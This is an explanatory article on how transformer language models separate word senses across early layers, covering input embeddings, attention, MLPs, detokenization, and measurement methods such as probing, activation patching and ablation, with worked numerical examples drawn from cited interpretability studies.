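# Where word senses are built in the early layers of a transformer

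## What it means to ask where a word sense is built

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, gives every token a vector (a long list of numbers), and changes those vectors through a stack of layers. A token's first vector, its input embedding, comes from a fixed table, so "lamb" starts with the same numbers in a recipe as in a story about a farm.

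Older systems such as word2vec had only the table, which gave each word one vector combining all its meanings, and nothing downstream could separate them. A transformer can. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) plots the vectors that BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, produces for the word "die" in different sentences. Three of the word's meanings form clean, separate clusters. To ask where a word sense is built is to ask where, between the table and the plotted layer, the network separated these meanings.

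A word sense is one of the distinct meanings a written word can have. Linguists distinguish homonyms, whose senses are unrelated (the bank that lends money, the bank of a river), from polysemes, whose senses are related (a lamb in a field, lamb on a plate). Polysemes are much more common, and one estimate puts them at around 80% of English words. The disambiguating cue is the word in the context that determines which sense applies.

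### Following "lamb" through two layers

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) uses the pair "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", which differ only in the cue, "marinated" or "friendly". Suppose "lamb" is a single token.

Before any layer runs, the model looks up the embedding of "lamb", which is the same in both sentences. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model widely used in this field, also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes. If "marinated" splits into more tokens than "friendly", "lamb" comes a place or two later and its starting vector is slightly different. For this reason, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) states that the embedding-layer vector is the same in every context "up to positional variation".

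Each layer has two parts. The first is an attention sublayer, made up of several attention heads working in parallel. A head at "lamb" compares the vector there with the vectors at the other positions it can attend to, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions. If most of the weight falls on "marinated", most of the information the head adds at "lamb" is about "marinated". Rivière and Trott found a head of this type in the third layer of Pythia-14M, a very small open model. On average, it puts 0.76 of its weight on the cue.

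The MLP, or feed-forward sublayer, comes next. It applies the same function to each position, without access to the others. At "lamb", its input is now the embedding plus whatever attention brought in. Because the function is non-linear, it can respond to the combination, so "marinated" and "lamb" together can produce an output that neither would produce alone. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, found that the best-fitting linear map for each of BERT's MLPs left 30 to 60% of the variance in its output unexplained, so the non-linearity matters in practice.

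The second layer repeats the procedure on vectors that the first layer has already updated. The vector at "marinated" now contains some information from its neighbours, so a head that attends back to it retrieves a cue that includes some of that context.

Neither sublayer overwrites the vector at "lamb". Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Write e for the embedding, and a₁ and m₁ for what attention and the MLP add in the first layer:

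vector after layer L = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Subtracting the "friendly" version of this sum from the "marinated" version cancels the embedding, position aside, and leaves only the differences between attention outputs and between MLP outputs. The first difference has to come from attention, because until then the MLP receives the same input in both sentences and returns the same output. Attention must therefore bring in the cue, but the MLP may then transform it substantially, and may well account for most of the final gap between the two vectors. So even in this small example, "where was the sense built?" could reasonably be answered with either the sublayer that brought in the cue or the one that transformed it.

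Because the stream is a sum, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The embedding is therefore still one of the terms at the top of the network, and so is anything the second layer contributed.

Separating the contributions to a vector is slightly harder in BERT. GPT-2 normalises the input to each sublayer and leaves the running total unchanged, whereas BERT normalises the total after every sublayer, which rescales everything added before. Mickus and colleagues showed that BERT's vector still splits exactly into four terms, for the input, attention, the MLPs and accumulated constants. The input term dominates early on, but its share falls to about 0.045 at the last layer. They also warn that the terms are not independent, since each sublayer works on the output of the earlier ones.

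### Why the cue has to come before the word

GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen are all left-to-right models, trained to predict each token from the ones before it. If the next token were available as input, there would be nothing to predict, so a mask sets every head's weight on later positions to zero. The mask applies in every layer, so later tokens can't affect earlier positions even indirectly. The vector at "lamb" after the tenth layer depends only on vectors at or before "lamb" after the ninth, those depend only on vectors at or before "lamb" after the eighth, and so on down to the embeddings.

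A left-to-right model computes the same vector at every layer for "lamb" in "The lamb was marinated" and "The lamb was friendly", because it can't use the words that come after. It may still interpret each sentence correctly, but the evidence of that will be at a later position, such as "marinated" or the full stop. BERT attends in both directions, so even its first layer can bring a cue to "lamb" from either side.

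This gives a quick check on any experiment that measures a left-to-right model at the ambiguous word itself. Rivière and Trott applied it to their own materials and dropped the ambiguous verbs in their source dataset, because the cue to a verb's sense comes after it ("broke the promise"). That left 504 sentence pairs built around nouns, 318 of them polysemous and 186 homonymous. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) also passes the check, since it compares "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" and measures the model at "bank".

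Other test sentences are less clear-cut. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studies three left-to-right models, using sentences such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These are identical up to and including "bank", so no measurement at "bank" can find a difference. The paper also compares "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Here the vectors at "bank" will differ, but "river" and "deposit" come too late to affect them. The only text before "bank" is "The" in one sentence and "I need to go to the" in the other, which is at best a weak hint about the sense.

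In a left-to-right model, a word near the start of a sentence has less context to draw on, even when the cue comes before it. Marques and colleagues therefore caution against reading a low separation score in such a model as weak sensitivity to context without accounting for the word's position. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) describes repeating the text in the input as a common workaround. The second "lamb" then comes after the whole first copy, including the cue.

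### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is how similar the vectors at "lamb" are in the two sentences. Researchers measure this with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors and runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). Vectors in GPT-2 Small have 768 numbers, but two invented numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the embedding of "lamb" is (3, 3) in both sentences, so the distance is 0. If the first layer changes it to (4, 3) after "marinated" and (3, 4) after "friendly", the cosine is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. If the second layer changes these to (5, 0) and (6, 8), the cosine is 30 / (5×10) = 0.6 and the distance is 0.40. The second layer doubled the length of the "friendly" vector without turning it, which doesn't affect the distance because cosine ignores length.

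A distance of 0.40 between two senses is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two uses of the same sense would be, because any change of context moves the vector. Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat", along with similar reordered pairs, and found a median distance of 0.113 in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Sense separation accounts for this by measuring how much further apart a word's vectors lie across senses than within one. If "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" are 0.40 apart while "marinated lamb" and "roast lamb" are 0.15 apart, the separation is 0.25. *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) computes a score of this type from angles. A few dominant dimensions can distort cosine similarity, and even an accurate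 measure of how much two senses differ at a given layer cannot establish that the difference affects what the model does next.

Probing instead tests whether a simple classifier can recover the sense from the vector. Coenen and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for each sense in a set of labelled sentences, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This scored 71.1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure out of 100, against 64.8 for always guessing the word's most frequent sense. When Mickus and colleagues gave a probe only the input term of BERT's vector, it scored about 58% on their test, barely above the 57% from guessing the most frequent sense. A probe given only the attention term scored about 67%, and one given only the MLP term scored about 65%.

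A successful probe shows that the sense is readable at that layer, but not that the layer computed it. If the second layer wrote the sense into the residual stream, a probe may find it at the ninth because nothing removed it. A successful probe also doesn't show that any later layer uses the sense, a point that Marques and colleagues take from the wider literature on probing.

To test whether the model uses the information in a vector, a researcher has to intervene. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both sentences, copies an internal vector from one run into the same place in the other, and then runs the remaining layers. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the model gives "stew" a probability of 0.20 after "the marinated lamb" and 0.01 after "the friendly lamb". Suppose also that copying the "marinated" vector at "lamb" into the "friendly" run after the second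 layer raises the probability of "stew" to 0.12. The patch has closed 0.11 of the 0.19 gap, a bit over half, so the vector at that point contained something about the context that later layers used. The rest of the gap could have several causes. The obvious one is that later heads can still attend directly to "friendly", which the patch did not change. For the same reason, a weak effect from an early patch is poor evidence that the sense was absent there.

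The same patch on the input embedding would have no effect, since the two embeddings are identical. A patch after the ninth layer transfers everything the first nine layers have written, so a strong effect there does not show that the ninth layer built the sense.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value from some other input. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measures how often GPT-2 favours words that fit the right sense of an ambiguous word, such as "loan" and "account" for one sense of "bank" and "river" and "shore" for the other. With nothing removed, the model does so 73% of the time. Suppose deleting one attention head lowered this to 60%, while deleting another head from the same layer lowered it only to 72%. The first head would matter to the task, and the comparison would make it less likely that any damage to that layer would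 have the same effect. Rivière and Trott use control heads in this way. The result would not show whether the head worked out the sense or only supplied something that the computation depends on. Other components can also sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Which layer is "layer 1"?

Papers count layers differently. Scott and colleagues number GPT-2's twelve layers from 0 to 11, so their "layer 9" is the tenth. Ma and colleagues find that GPT-2 separates English homonyms best at "layer 9", which they place at 75% of its depth, making it the ninth of twelve layers. Rivière and Trott also count from 1. Marques and colleagues explain that standard software returns the embedding plus one vector per layer, or thirteen vectors for a twelve-layer model, so numbering that list from 0 makes the embedding "layer 0". Mickus and colleagues use "layer 0" for the state of BERT before its first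 sublayer, but in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), "L0" is the output of the first layer.

| Point in a twelve-layer model | Layers numbered 0 to 11 | Layers numbered 1 to 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input embedding | no number | 0, where it has one |
| After the first layer | 0 | 1 |
| After the second layer | 1 | 2 |
| After the last layer | 11 | 12 |

An offset of one in layer numbering can change what a result means at the bottom of the network. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) reports that in BERT the senses of "left" are blended together at layer 0 and further apart by layer 4. If layer 0 is the input embedding, the senses are blended there by construction. If it is the output of the first layer, the blending is a finding, because the senses are still together after one round of attention to the context.

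### Three answers

Researchers have given three broad answers to where a word's senses are separated. One is that the senses are already present in the input embedding. On this view, the vector for "lamb" contains the animal and the meat superimposed, and the layers strengthen the part that fits the context and suppress the rest.

Another view is that word senses are built in the first few layers, where attention and MLP sublayers combine word fragments into a single word-level vector (a step known as detokenization) and determine the word's sense in the process. On this view, later layers leave that meaning largely unchanged and use it for other purposes.

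On the gradual view, sense separation builds up over much of the network rather than in one short stretch of layers. Many components contribute to it, and it may peak in the middle layers or near the end.

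## First view: the input embedding already contains the senses

The best evidence that a single fixed vector can hold several senses at once, such as the animal and the meat for "lamb", predates transformers and comes from word2vec and similar systems.

### An ambiguous word as a weighted average

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, start from a thought experiment. Suppose someone went through the whole training text, replaced every "bank" with either bank₁ (money) or bank₂ (river), and trained a vector for each. Under their model of text, the single vector that the original text gives "bank" is approximately the average of those two, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

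v(bank) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) × v(bank₁) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) × v(bank₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur. Suppose "bank" occurs 1,000 times, 800 of them about money and 200 about rivers, and the sense vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 10). Then the vector for "bank" is 0.8 × (10, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10) = (8, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the money sense and 0.24 with the river sense. The vector includes the rarer sense, but that sense has little effect on its direction. If the two senses were equally common, the vector would be (5, 5), with a similarity of 0.71 to each.

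The formula comes from a simple model in which a topic generates each short window of text, and words whose vectors align with the topic are much more likely to appear. From this, Arora and colleagues derive that a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. Of the 1,000 windows around "bank", 800 contain words like "loan" and have one average vector, and 200 contain words like "fishing" and have another. The overall average is 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, and a linear transformation keeps those proportions. Unlike a transformer, the model ignores word order within a window.

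To test the formula, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both members of each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia. They then trained a vector for each invented word. With ten pairs, the trained vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the vector that the formula predicts. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training method. For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from the definitions and examples in WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The cosine between the word's own vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.1 with the space spanned by three sense vectors.

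Getting the senses back out is harder, because infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to (8, 2) and the sum doesn't show which pair is right. Arora and colleagues solved this by using the rest of the vocabulary. They looked for about 2,000 shared directions, called discourse atoms, such that every word's embedding is approximately a sum of at most five. Of the five atoms for "tie", one is near "trousers" and "blouse", another is near "scoreline" and "goalless", and another is near "wires" and "cables". The fifth is about opera singers, which is a mistake, and the researchers report that the last atom or two are often wrong. Still, when the method had to pick the true senses of a word from 20 candidates, it found 75% of them, and 65% of its picks were right. Non-native English speakers did about as well.

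The same paper also gives a procedure that uses context to select among a word's atoms. It weights each atom by how strongly it features in the word, times how well it fits the surrounding text, divided by how common it is overall. In the "bank" example, the word itself gives the money atom a weight of 0.8 and the river atom 0.2. Suppose a sentence about fishing fits the money atom at 0.05 and the river atom at 0.95, and the two are equally common. The products are 0.04 and 0.19, so river gets 0.19/0.23, or about 83% of the weight, and the vector in context is roughly (1.7, 8.3). On about 2,000 pairs of words in context, similarities computed this way correlated at 0.652 with human ratings. Two kinds of fixed vector scored 0.573 and 0.622, and the best competing method, which retrained a separate vector for each sense, scored 0.657. Selecting from a fixed vector is therefore a workable way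 to disambiguate words, at least on this task.

### Do transformer embeddings work the same way?

A transformer learns its embedding table together with all the layers above it, so the table has no obvious need to store what word2vec's vectors had to. It stores a good deal of meaning, but the evidence that it stores separate senses is weaker.

The most suggestive example is "rock" in BERT. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, lists the words whose fixed vectors lie closest to it. The closest is "rocks", followed by "stone" (similarity 0.46), "metal" (0.38) and "pop" (0.37), then "punk", "boulder" and "cliff". The averaging formula predicts this mixture of geology and music, but this is only one word. Grindrod also points out that the more direct evidence came from word2vec-type vectors, where a classifier could tell from a single vector whether a word is ambiguous,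 and that nobody had yet shown the same for a transformer's embeddings.

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, examined the embedding table of RoBERTa-base, which has BERT's architecture but a revised training procedure. They sorted all 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly word fragments, special symbols and very small groups, and judged 67 of the rest to be clearly grouped by meaning, such as clusters of body parts, clothing, family relations and sports teams.

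Reading clusters by eye is subjective, so Grindrod and Grindrod also used published ratings of words for properties such as pleasantness and concreteness. In one cluster of 340 rated words, including "horrible", "ridiculous" and "disgusting", 79% fell into the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% of all the rated words in the vocabulary. None of 100,000 random sets of the same size was nearly as skewed. In total, 73 clusters were skewed on at least one of five such properties. The evidence is weaker for taboo words, where two of the six clusters that passed the test had only one rated token each, and for iconicity (how much a word's form resembles its meaning), where Grindrod and Grindrod suspect the result reflects word length.

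This is good evidence against the idea that input embeddings are placeholders and all meaning enters later. It is not evidence about whether one embedding contains several senses, because the clustering method puts each token in exactly one cluster. "Bank" has to go with either the money words or the river words, whatever its vector contains. The nearest thing to a hint is a cluster they describe as colours and flavours, which has "orange", "chocolate" and "tomato" near its centre. "Orange" and "chocolate" each name both a colour and a flavour, so superimposed senses could explain why the two categories share a cluster, but they did not test this.

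Larger models show a similar pattern. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared distances between input embeddings with human ratings of word pairs, using 153 saved stages of Pythia-12B's training and 186 of OLMo-7B's. The match with one set of similarity ratings came close to its final level within 10,000 training steps, out of more than 140,000 for Pythia. Pythia's final correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for pairs of similar things, such as "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 for pairs that are merely associated, such as "car" and "road". GloVe, one of the older systems that Arora and colleagues studied, scored 0.59 and 0.50.

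That difference makes it harder to apply the older result to Pythia. Discourse atoms are groups of words that occur in the same kind of text, such as "scoreline", "equaliser" and "replay", so the words are related more by association than by similarity. "Loan" and "river" are also related to "bank" by association. If Pythia's embeddings encode little association, much of the information that separates the two senses of "bank" may be added in the layers.

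The statistics of the training text, however, give a separate reason to expect some mixing. *Context Staircase* (2026) traces the arrangement of a language model's embeddings to statistics about which tokens follow which in that text. In a corpus of 36 billion tokens, these statistics alone arrange the weekdays in a cycle. For an ambiguous word, they combine all its occurrences, whatever the sense. If 80% of the uses of "bank" are about money, the probability that "loan" comes next is 0.8 times its probability after the money sense plus 0.2 times its probability after the river sense. An embedding that reflects these statistics will reflect a mixture of the senses, although training need not store it as an exact weighted sum.

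*Backpack Language Models* (2023) goes further by building selection into the architecture. A Backpack learns several fixed "sense vectors" for each word, and the context affects only the weights used to sum them. A version with 170 million parameters had the same prediction error as an ordinary transformer with 124 million, so a model can predict text well even if context does nothing except weight fixed vectors. This precedent is weaker than it sounds because the sum at a given position can include sense vectors from other words in the context. Also, the component that computes the weights is itself a 124-million-parameter transformer, so an ordinary stack of layers still selects the senses.

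### The embedding's share of a BERT vector

If the senses are in the embedding, it is natural to ask how much of the embedding survives to the higher layers. As the previous section described, Mickus and colleagues split a BERT vector e into four terms:

e = i + h + f + c

Here i is the input embedding (with position and all later rescaling), h is attention, f is the MLPs and c is the constants. A term's share is its dot product with e, divided by the squared length of e. The shares always add up to one. For example, suppose i, h, f and c are (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1). Their sum e is (3, 4), which has squared length 25. The dot products are 3, 7, 11 and 4, so the shares are 0.12, 0.28, 0.44 and 0.16.

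In BERT-base, the input term's share shrinks towards 0.045. The MLP term's share is 0.4 or more at most layers, while the attention term's never averages more than 0.3 at any layer. The MLP term is larger partly because each layer adds the MLP's output last, so it goes through fewer rescalings than attention's. The constants are the largest term at the eleventh layer and make up as much as 23% of the final vector.

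A term can have a large share without carrying the sense, so Mickus and colleagues tested for the sense directly on SemCor, a collection of English text with hand-labelled word senses. One method gives each occurrence the most common label among the five nearest occurrences of the same word, and the other trains a probe. The baseline, always choosing a word's most frequent sense, again scores 57%, and random guessing scores 24%.

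| Part of the BERT vector | Nearest neighbours (%) | Probe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input embedding | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Attention | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| MLPs | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| Constants | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| Input embedding + attention | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| All four | 63.9 | 66.0 |

Adding the input embedding to the attention term made no difference to the probe's performance. The MLP term seems to hurt performance slightly, since the probe does a little worse on the full vector than on the attention term alone, even though MLPs contribute more than attention when BERT predicts a missing word.

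This result does not refute the first view, because it was close to guaranteed whether or not the embedding contains both senses. The input embedding of "bank" is the same at every occurrence, so a probe given only that vector can use almost nothing except which sense is more common. The extra percentage point above 57% could come from word position or from the rescaling factors, which depend on the rest of the computation. Some of the sense information in the attention and MLP terms may also have come from the embedding, since attention and the MLPs work on it.

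### Same word against same meaning

A 2026 paper by Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measures how much of the similarity between two occurrences comes from the word and how much from the meaning. It covers 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs and nine models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2-70B. The design crosses two factors:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
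| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "bank" (river), "bank" (river) | "bank" (river), "bank" (money) |
| Different word | "bank" (river), "shore" | "bank" (river), an unrelated word |

Ait Hou and Hwa use cosine similarity to compare the activations of the neurons inside the MLP at the target word in each pair of sentences. They compute a ratio, R_lex. The numerator is the similarity for the same word with different meanings, minus the similarity for different words with the same meaning. The denominator is the similarity when both word and meaning match, minus the similarity when neither does. With invented similarities of 0.80 (both match), 0.70 (word only), 0.45 (meaning only) and 0.30 (neither), R_lex is (0.70 − 0.45) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.5. A value above zero means that sharing a word raises similarity more than sharing a meaning does, and a value of one means that the word accounts for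 the whole effect.

In GPT-2, R_lex falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.45 by the fifth, stays between 0.42 and 0.46 through the tenth, and then drops to 0.29 in the twelfth. It starts higher in larger models, at 0.91 in both Pythia-12B and LLaMA-2-13B, and ends below 0.3 in both. It stays above zero at every layer of every model. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that many of the neurons researchers believe respond to several unrelated concepts actually respond to one written word.

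They also claim that the effect does not come only from the token embeddings. As evidence, they compare it with a baseline, R_lex calculated from the raw embeddings before any layer runs, which the main text gives as 0.71 to 0.88 (the full results go up to 0.89). The comparison gives the claim little support. R_lex in the network exceeds the baseline only in the first layer, only in the left-to-right models, and only by 0.015 to 0.096. In GPT-2, it is 0.735 in the first layer, against a baseline of 0.713, and falls to 0.629 in the second. BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions, are below their baselines from the first layer on. This is what one would expect if the embedding already contains the word's identity and that information fades as context comes in. The small rise in the first layer could be real amplification, but the baseline is measured on embedding dimensions and the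 network value on MLP neurons, so a gap of 0.02 is hard to interpret.

The baseline is more useful as evidence about the embeddings themselves. Before any layer runs, two occurrences of "bank" have the same vector whether or not their senses match, leaving aside inflected forms such as "banks". One minus R_lex is therefore the fraction of the gap between an unrelated word and the word itself that a synonym closes. This is about 29% for GPT-2 and about 11% for Pythia-12B, so synonyms start out closer together than unrelated words, in line with the clusters in RoBERTa. Grammar may explain some of this, since synonyms share a part of speech and randomly paired words often don't.

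Ait Hou and Hwa also find that word identity takes up very few dimensions. For 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation from the word's own, which removes most of the meaning and leaves the form, and then found the main directions of these differences. Deleting 20 of those directions, under 1% of the total in both models they tested, cut R_lex from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. Deleting 50 brought it below zero. The published breakdown lists the similarity for the same word as rising and the similarity for synonyms as falling, which would widen the gap between them, but the paper reports that the gap closed. The signs are probably reversed, since the figures roughly add up with the opposite ones.

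### A vector with every sense has not chosen one

The main objection to the first view is that the input embedding does not identify the sense of any one occurrence of a word. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes this point about the weighted average for "bank", which it describes as a summary of the word over the corpus. In the worked example, the vector is (8, 2) in both a sentence about mortgages and a sentence about fishing, so sense separation at that point is zero. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) recommends studying embedding tables partly because they consist of weights, so their contents affect every text the model processes. For word senses this is also a limitation, because the vector is the same whatever the context. Even in Arora and colleagues' procedure, the shift from 20% river to 83% river came entirely from the surrounding words.

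A river-like vector at "bank" after a few layers wouldn't show that the layers selected the sense from the embedding, either. Suppose attention adds (0, 10) from "fishing" to the embedding (8, 2). The result, (8, 12), has a similarity of 0.83 with the river sense. If the embedding were (8, 0), with no river component, the same addition would give (8, 10), with a similarity of 0.78. Because the results are so similar, telling the two cases apart requires changing the embedding and seeing what the later layers lose.

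*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) removes meaning from the input embeddings by using frozen vectors that encode images of the characters. These vectors cluster by token length, and the paper concludes that any semantic structure must then arise entirely within the layers. So a transformer doesn't need word senses in its embedding table. This doesn't establish that an ordinary transformer ignores the ones it has, because a network that starts with uninformative inputs may learn to compensate for them. A study cited in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* instead used word2vec vectors as a transformer's input embeddings and found no loss of accuracy in classifying documents, although a few misread words would hardly matter in that task.

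The persistence of word form is not evidence for the first view either. A high R_lex at the tenth layer means that "bank" still resembles "bank" whatever it means, and a resemblance shared by both senses cannot distinguish them. The relevant comparison in the same data is between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share only the word. In GPT-2, the similarity scores for these two kinds of pairs are close in the first layer and further apart by the seventh.

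In newer models, a word's form can persist at the expense of its meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with a third sentence that reuses most of its words but means something else. The test is whether the two sentences with the same meaning are the closest pair at each layer. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words caused errors throughout the network, though fewer in the deeper layers. Even models trained to judge similarity of meaning struggled when only an attribute or a relation differed, such as a colour or who did what to whom. In a separate test, a probe recovered a token's identity most easily in the earliest layers, least easily around the middle, and somewhat more easily again later on. The layers where identity was hardest to recover were also where the models most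 often confused shared wording with shared meaning, so a weaker trace of a word's form does not imply that its meaning has replaced it.

The first view may still be right that the embedding sets a default sense. If the embedding leans towards the common sense, as (8, 2) does, then the rarer sense should need a stronger cue, and a model with no cue should lean towards money. The layers still have to apply the cue. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* accepts that the input embedding contains several senses, but in its BERT example the senses of "left" are not mostly separate until layer 2, and even then the separation is incomplete.

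## Second view: the first few layers assemble the word's representation

Many words have no input embedding of their own, so their senses can't be stored in one. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, so the layers have to build a vector for the whole word by combining the pieces at the position of the last one. This process is called detokenization. On the second view, the early layers assemble word senses in a similar way.

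### How researchers found detokenization

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trace the term "detokenization" to Elhage and others. In 2022, Elhage's group found neurons in its language models that responded to words the tokenizer had split in two, such as "Libertarian".

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, then looked for similar neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound terms whose words mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word without the other. They found many, but in a much larger body of text, each one also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases.

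Identifying the phrase takes a combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond mostly to different things. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token pair in the data. Combining neurons this way lets a layer represent far more phrases than it has neurons, and the overlap between combinations does little harm because only one phrase of a given length can end at any one token. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel on the same input, so the first layer's MLP receives only the current token. The second layer's MLP is the first that can respond to a pair.

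Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested at which layer the vector at a word's last fragment comes to represent the whole word, mainly in Llama 2 7B. In one test they split single-token words such as "cats" into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", then found the embedding-table entry closest to the last piece's vector at every layer. Matches with the whole word became common from about the eighth layer and peaked around the fifteenth, at more than 80% of words. When they split words with typos instead, the peak was about 40%.

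Words that the tokenizer always splits have no entry in the embedding table to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector at the last fragment into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The peaks in the two tests are eight or more layers apart. The tests used different words, but they also have different requirements. The model may be able to use a vector long before that vector resembles an entry in the embedding table.

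Kaplan and colleagues then looked at how the model assembles a word from its fragments. In the first two or three layers, the last fragment of a two-fragment word attends much more to the fragment before it than a one-token word does to the word before it. In later layers it attends less than the one-token word does. After the early attention step, the MLPs seem to matter most. The researchers split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word (in about 5% of layers), and deleted them. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random had almost no effect.

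They also checked whether the model needs the assembled word. When they split a country's name in two, Llama 2 could name the country's capital 88% of the time. Deleting random outputs reduced this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. This is decent evidence for one part of the second view, that later layers use a representation earlier layers assembled.

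Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover nearby tokens from a vector inside Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy drops sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding token and for the current one. Other tokens show no such drop. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. The drop is a tendency over thousands of words and doesn't reliably identify individual ones. When the researchers used it to list the words and names that a model treats as units, they recovered only 1.6% of the multi-token words in a Wikipedia sample for Llama 2 7B, and 0.1% for Llama 3 8B.

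### What GPT-2's first layer attends to

Kamoda and colleagues showed that some of this is visible in a model's weights, without running it on any text. They used the smallest GPT-2, where the input at each position is a token embedding e plus a learned vector p for the position. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score that a first-layer head at position i gives to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)

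where W is a matrix and b a vector, both fixed for each head after training. A higher score means more attention. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and three of them matter most for detokenization.

The term eᵢWeⱼ depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. With "iens" as the current token, head 7 (counting from 0) scores "sap" highest and "Al" second, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". With "Jackson", it favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They also tested how well each head's scores pick out the tokens that often come before a given token in real text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, while head 1, which mostly gives high scores to copies of the current token, scored 0.40.

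The terms pᵢWpⱼ and bpⱼ depend only on position. One oscillates and the other climbs steadily towards the current position, and their sum concentrates attention on the nearest tokens. On web text, head 7 attended to nearby positions much as predicted from its weights. GPT-2's design doesn't require this preference for neighbours, so the model must have learned it.

A one-token word doesn't need to combine with its neighbour, so a detokenizing head should attend less to the previous token in that case. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet found how GPT-2 does this, which leaves an essential gap in their analysis.

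### Two fragments in Llama 2

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the MLPs. They took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, so that "poor" became "po|or". They then compared the vector at the last fragment with the vector of the intact word, both taken after the 31st of the model's 32 layers. The cosine similarity between the two, which they call canonicity, is 0.91 for "po|or", so the model has more or less recovered "poor". For "err|or" it is only 0.48.

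Busigin and Pinter also checked canonicity against the model's next-word predictions. The model's top prediction was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. In one failure, the model's predictions after "advance|d" include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

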